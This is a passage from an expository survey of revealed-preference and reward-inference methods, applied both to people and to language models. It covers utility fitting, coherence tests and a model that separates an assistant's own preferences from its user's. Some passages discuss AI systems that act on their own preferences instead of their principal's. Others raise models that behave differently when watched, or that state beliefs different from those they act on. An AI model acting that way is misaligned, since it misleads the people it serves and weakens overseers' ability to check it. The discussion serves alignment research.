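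In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared observers who knew how a simulated person was biased with observers who always assumed the logit rule. The wrong assumption harmed the observers' inferences far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because she could not see a larger one further away. An observer using the logit rule concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

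Steinhardt and Evans had warned that observers can also be wrong about what a person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

They tested five kinds of error with simulated people on four grids of 400 squares, some of which contained lava. Each person demonstrated the best route available to her, and a robot inferred how much she disliked lava and long journeys. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by being wrong about her options, over 24 runs for each kind of error. A negative figure means the mistake helped.

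| The robot's list of her options | Best route was open to her | Best route was not open to her |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | 0.04 | – |
| Includes some she did not have | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the mistakes usually made no difference. A single run, with a loss of 24.7, accounts for half of the average loss of 2.06. Losses this large happen when the person's route is worse than every other route the robot thinks she could have taken. If she has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava, a robot that thinks shorter and safer routes were available concludes that she likes lava and long routes.

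Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes this worst combination less likely. But a long list misleads an observer about the commuter, because it includes a road she believes is closed. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava. The robot lost 0.67 because of this small difference.

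The experiments and the worst-case theorems differ mainly in how much the observer has to infer. Hong and colleagues' observer had to infer one number and Freedman and colleagues' robot two weights, while Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every possible step. Having few unknowns removes most of the freedom that makes small mistakes dangerous. Rust gained the same protection by assuming that Zurcher's costs rose linearly.

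In 2025 Skalse and Abate extended the theorems by analysing what behaviour reveals about agents who do not discount exponentially, such as people who give in to temptations they had planned to resist. People who are still learning remain a hard case. Hong and colleagues simulated such people with programs that had only partly learned to pilot a spacecraft, and the errors in the inferred reward were consistent with their bound. Rewards were evidently easier to infer from these programs than from the worst-case learners in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 2026 theorem, but nobody has shown which of the two human learners resemble.

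## Revealed preference applied to AI models, 2023 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far were built to infer what a person wants. Since 2023, economists and AI researchers have also used them to infer AI systems' preferences from their choices. Nobody specifies in advance every trade-off a language model will make, and the model may be choosing a product or a diagnosis for someone. Here, as for Samuelson's successors, a preference is a pattern in choices, whether or not the system feels anything.

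### Shopping tests for GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, budgets to divide between two goods and tested whether its choices satisfied the generalised axiom. The four tasks involved risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that the model's average score on Afriat's efficiency measure was above 0.997 in every task, equivalent to wasting less than 0.3% of its budget on average. People scored lower in comparable experiments.

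A high score does not require much deliberation, since the shopper who splits her money by habit would score a perfect 1. Andrews accepts that the tests were powerful enough for their purpose but notes that they used few budgets and only two goods, which gave choices fewer chances to contradict each other. The prompt also affected consistency in a 2025 study that Andrews cites, where telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its compliance with the axiom.

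### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

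P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also described small Markov processes in which one situation was more likely than another to end well. Larger models' utilities for the starting situations came closer to a value function computed from rewards at the end. This pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic.

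The most widely noticed results were exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve a × log N + b to the utility of N lives, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives appeared to have the same utility as 1 Japanese life. When a is small, the utility of saving 10 lives is barely higher than that of saving 1, so a slight preference between countries is enough to produce a rate of 10 to 1.

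Averaging over both orders also hides one kind of sensitivity to the prompt, because a model that always answers "A" would look indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Nothing happens after the model answers, so its answers are what economists call stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge.

### Improved options that lose

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argued that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that prefers the partial recovery of a species to some alternative should also prefer its full recovery, so its rate of choosing the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves.

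Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step curves never fell. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. The curves that fell therefore reflect contradictions among the models' choices, and few came from misunderstanding which version was better.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady growth, but they did find that coherence improved when GPT-5.4 models reasoned before answering:

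| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant rise, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |

The last two columns complicate this. A flat curve never falls, so a model that ignores the improvements gets a perfect score. Fewer curves rose significantly with reasoning, which suggests that part of the gain came from models giving the same answer for every version. That may be sensible if the alternative is trivial, but then the comparison tests nothing, like a pair of budgets that do not cross. The test is also strict, since a single small dip makes a whole curve fail. On average, a rising curve fitted the choice rates closely (an R² of 0.93). Language models seem to have a rough ranking of outcomes with many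 local contradictions, which is less coherent than the value systems that Mazeika and colleagues described.

### An assistant that sometimes follows its own preferences

When an AI chooses for someone, its choices may reflect that person's preferences, its own, or some of each. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates them with the Luce Alignment Model. The probability that the AI chooses x from a menu S is

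α × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/v(S),

where u is the person's utility, v is the AI's, and u(S) and v(S) are their totals over the menu. Each part is Luce's rule, with u and v standing for the exponentials in the logit formula. *Compliance*, α, is how often the AI defers to the person, and *alignment* is how similar v is to u.

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for a woman whose utilities for soup, salad and cake are 3, 2 and 1. The assistant's own are 1, 2 and 3, and it defers to her half the time. These are the numbers in Suleymanov's first example, rescaled:

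| Menu | Her choices | The assistant's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad, cake | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Soup, salad | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |

The assistant's odds of ordering soup rather than salad are 1 to 1 when cake is available and 7 to 8 when it is not, which violates Luce's axiom. When cake is available, the assistant often orders it when following its own preferences, so most of its soup and salad orders come from deferring to her. Without cake, more of those orders reflect its own preferences.

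An analyst who sees both sets of choices can use this shift to find α. Subtracting α times her choices from the assistant's should leave choices that follow Luce's rule, with the same odds on both menus:

(1/3 − α/2) / (1/3 − α/3) = (7/15 − 3α/5) / (8/15 − 2α/5).

The only solution is α = 1/2. Rescaling what remains on the full menu gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the assistant's utilities are 1, 2 and 3. The method works whenever the two sets of choices differ. If they are identical, the assistant may share her tastes, or it may have different tastes and always defer to her. A small drop in compliance would be harmless in the first case but could be harmful in the second.

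An analyst who sees only the assistant's choices cannot detect a swap of u with v and α with 1 − α. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, and choices that violate Luce's axiom, this swap is almost always the only ambiguity left, apart from the scale of each utility. The proof derives a cubic equation for each option, and the option's utility to each party is among the solutions. In an example with α = 3/4, the solutions for one option are 2, 0.8 and a spurious value of about 1.34. Only the pair 2 and 0.8 implies a compliance that also fits the other options, either 3/4 or 1/4. The analyst learns how far the two sets of preferences differ but not which set belongs to the person, though asking her might settle it.

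These results require many repeated choices from several menus, compliance that stays the same across menus, and two parties who each follow Luce's rule exactly. The last assumption is risky when the person's choices are hidden. Suppose the commuter who drives half the time and otherwise takes any bus, whatever its colour, has an assistant that always books exactly what she would choose. Her choices violate Luce's axiom. An analyst who sees only the bookings could fit them almost perfectly with a model of two parties, one who wants the car and another who wants a bus, each in control half the time. He would then report severe misalignment in a faithful assistant. If he could also see her choices, he would notice that they violate the axiom too.

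### Medical decisions and the beliefs behind them

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied how language models make choices under uncertainty. They gave four model configurations descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, or a condition causing a child's fever or an infant's crying. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers wanted to know how much weight the model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

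A model's decisions alone cannot separate its beliefs from how heavily it weighs different errors. Suppose a model is indifferent between diagnosing an illness and ruling it out. It may put the chance of illness at 50% and treat both errors as equally bad, or put it at 20% and treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false diagnosis. Aumann's two husbands posed the same problem. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked the AI model for the probability in a separate conversation, took the answer as its belief, and used a logit model to estimate how heavily it weighed each error. In this example, a stated 20% would imply that it gave a missed illness four times the weight of a false diagnosis.

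The table gives the share of decisions that match the best action under different estimates of the costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its stated probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

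The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own accounts do, partly because the researchers chose the costs to match those decisions. The decisions were also easy to fit in some settings because the models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferring explains.

Fitted costs did not carry over well between prompts. Yamin and colleagues gave models the correct probability of illness and predicted the resulting improvement by updating the models' beliefs but keeping the old costs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 with costs refitted to the new decisions. This showed that stating a probability also made the models act as if deferring were more costly. Lucas had warned economists that relationships can change when policy does, and here the estimated preferences themselves changed. Telling the models which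 costs to use worked better, but some adjusted too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

All these estimates assume that a model acts on the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had already devised two tests of this that require no knowledge of the costs. The first compares patients to whom a model gives the same chance of illness, such as 30%. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it clears, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. The second test checks whether, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are more useful if the patient is ill. The stated beliefs were imperfect summaries of what the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable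 Of?* (2025) likewise found that models' decisions about whether to take on tasks were approximately rational given their stated chances of success.

Neither test would catch a consistent distortion. If a model always stated 20% when it acted on a probability of 50%, 30% when it acted on 60%, and so on, its statements would carry the same information as the probabilities it acted on and rise in the same order. The model would pass both tests, but the estimate of its costs would be wrong. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5%, but a consistent distortion would not average out as random errors largely do. Asking for beliefs therefore replaces Aumann's ambiguity with the assumption that the model acts on the probabilities it states, which the tests can only partly check.

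### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using the axioms to train models as well as to test them. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, measure how badly the model's answers violate the axioms, and penalise the violations. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the developer can detect contradictions from the model's answers alone.

For probabilities, the penalty is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone can bet against both at those odds and make a sure profit of 5p for each £1 staked. For budgets, the penalty is how far Afriat's efficiency measure falls below 1. For investments whose returns depend on uncertain events, the penalty is zero exactly when a single set of probabilities and a concave utility function explain all the choices.

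Andrews reports no experiments with these penalties but cites related ones by others. Training small language models on their own outputs made their probabilities more coherent, and training on a Bayesian model's predictions improved probabilistic reasoning on new tasks. Reinforcement learning on forecasts reduced contradictions between them, although the training did not directly target contradictions. These results make the proposal plausible for beliefs, but there is less evidence for preferences. In one study, training on artificial purchases that satisfy the generalised axiom helped a model predict consumers' choices, which is different from making the model's own choices consistent.

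A model can remove a contradiction without improving its answers. The weather forecaster could avoid the penalty by changing its probabilities to 90% for rain and 10% for no rain, even in a desert. A medical system that gives no weight to missed illnesses can satisfy every axiom while sending sick people home. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals. If a model has a bad objective, making it more consistent could do harm, because its contradictions may have been all that stopped it from fully pursuing that objective.

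### What unlimited questions can settle

Experimenters can ask a language model almost anything, as often as they like, whereas Varian had to work with budgets that seldom crossed and Rust with engine prices that barely changed. Ajayi and colleagues could make about 420,000 queries per model, and Andrews suggests having a second model search for the budgets most likely to expose a contradiction. Asking people to state a belief before they act may affect what they do, but a language model can state its belief and act in separate conversations, with no memory of one during the other.

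Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so asking the same question ten times adds little. Rewording the question is more informative, and Andrews would count contradictions between paraphrases as violations. But rewording can also change the choices an experimenter is trying to explain, as the added probabilities did in the medical tasks. The experimenter then has to decide which prompts represent the model's preferences, much as a decision analyst had to choose between a client's prices and choices.

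A model may also behave differently when watched. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, where the AI might revert to its own preferences. Researchers would need to tell the AI and the person apart in the data from ordinary use, perhaps by matching one of the recovered utilities to the person's choices in the laboratory.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain even with a record of a model's answers to every possible prompt, because opposite preferences could still explain those answers. Experimenters have to assume that an AI is roughly rational, as they do with a commuter, but they have less experience with AI systems than with people to support the assumption.
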